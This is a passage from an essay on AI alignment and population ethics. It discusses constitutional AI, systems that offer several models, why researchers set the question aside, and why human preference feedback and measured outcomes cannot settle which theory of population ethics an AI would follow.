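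Developers already use constitutional AI, in which a language model revises its own responses to fit principles from a written list, and a model also judges which of two responses fits them better. Conitzer and colleagues quote the method's inventors as saying they chose their original list "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes. Conitzer and colleagues prefer a more principled process and point to work that draws on public input, but that input helps with population ethics only if people are asked about it. Almost everyone might support a principle such as "prefer the response that is best for humanity", but it doesn't specify whether "best" means more total welfare, higher average welfare or the welfare of those alive now.

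A developer could avoid needing a single answer by building several models. Halpern and colleagues describe systems that show users several answers, choose the model that best matches a user's stated preferences, or select a model at random so that different views keep appearing. This works well for advice, since Ann and Cara can use different chatbots, but it doesn't settle decisions that affect them both.

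### Why the question stays open

Researchers have had practical reasons to leave population ethics for later. Armstrong's agenda set it aside. Yudkowsky thought that arguing about what an aligned AI should do was enjoyable, easy and mostly a distraction from the technical work, without which nobody's wishes would matter. He required anyone who wanted to speculate on his mailing list about the kind of world his proposal would create to donate $10 for 48 hours or $1,000 for an unlimited pass. Putting the technical work first was reasonable in 2004, but if Gabriel is right that the choice of techniques limits the choice of values, it becomes riskier as AI systems gain influence.

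The usual training data consists of people's comparisons of responses to prompts, and the reward model has to generalise from a small number of them. If the prompt is a question about having a third child, a rater's preference for a kind and accurate answer reveals very little about whether they think a trillion drab lives are better than ten billion excellent ones. Many theories of population ethics would fit the same feedback equally well, so the feedback isn't enough to tell which one the system would follow if it had to choose.

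An answer also can't be checked against results, the way a developer can test a chess program by whether it wins. If an AI created D, and the people in it were glad to be alive and their number and welfare were exactly as predicted, Ann would call this a success and Cara would call it a disaster, and no further measurement would show which of them was right.

The disagreement is also easy to overlook at first. Forethought observes that people with very different values agree on goods such as health and wealth, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Ann and Cara could both be satisfied for decades with an AI that cured diseases and reduced poverty. Their views would conflict once the easy improvements ran out and the AI had to choose between creating more people and making a smaller population happier. By then, it might be too late to change the AI's goals.
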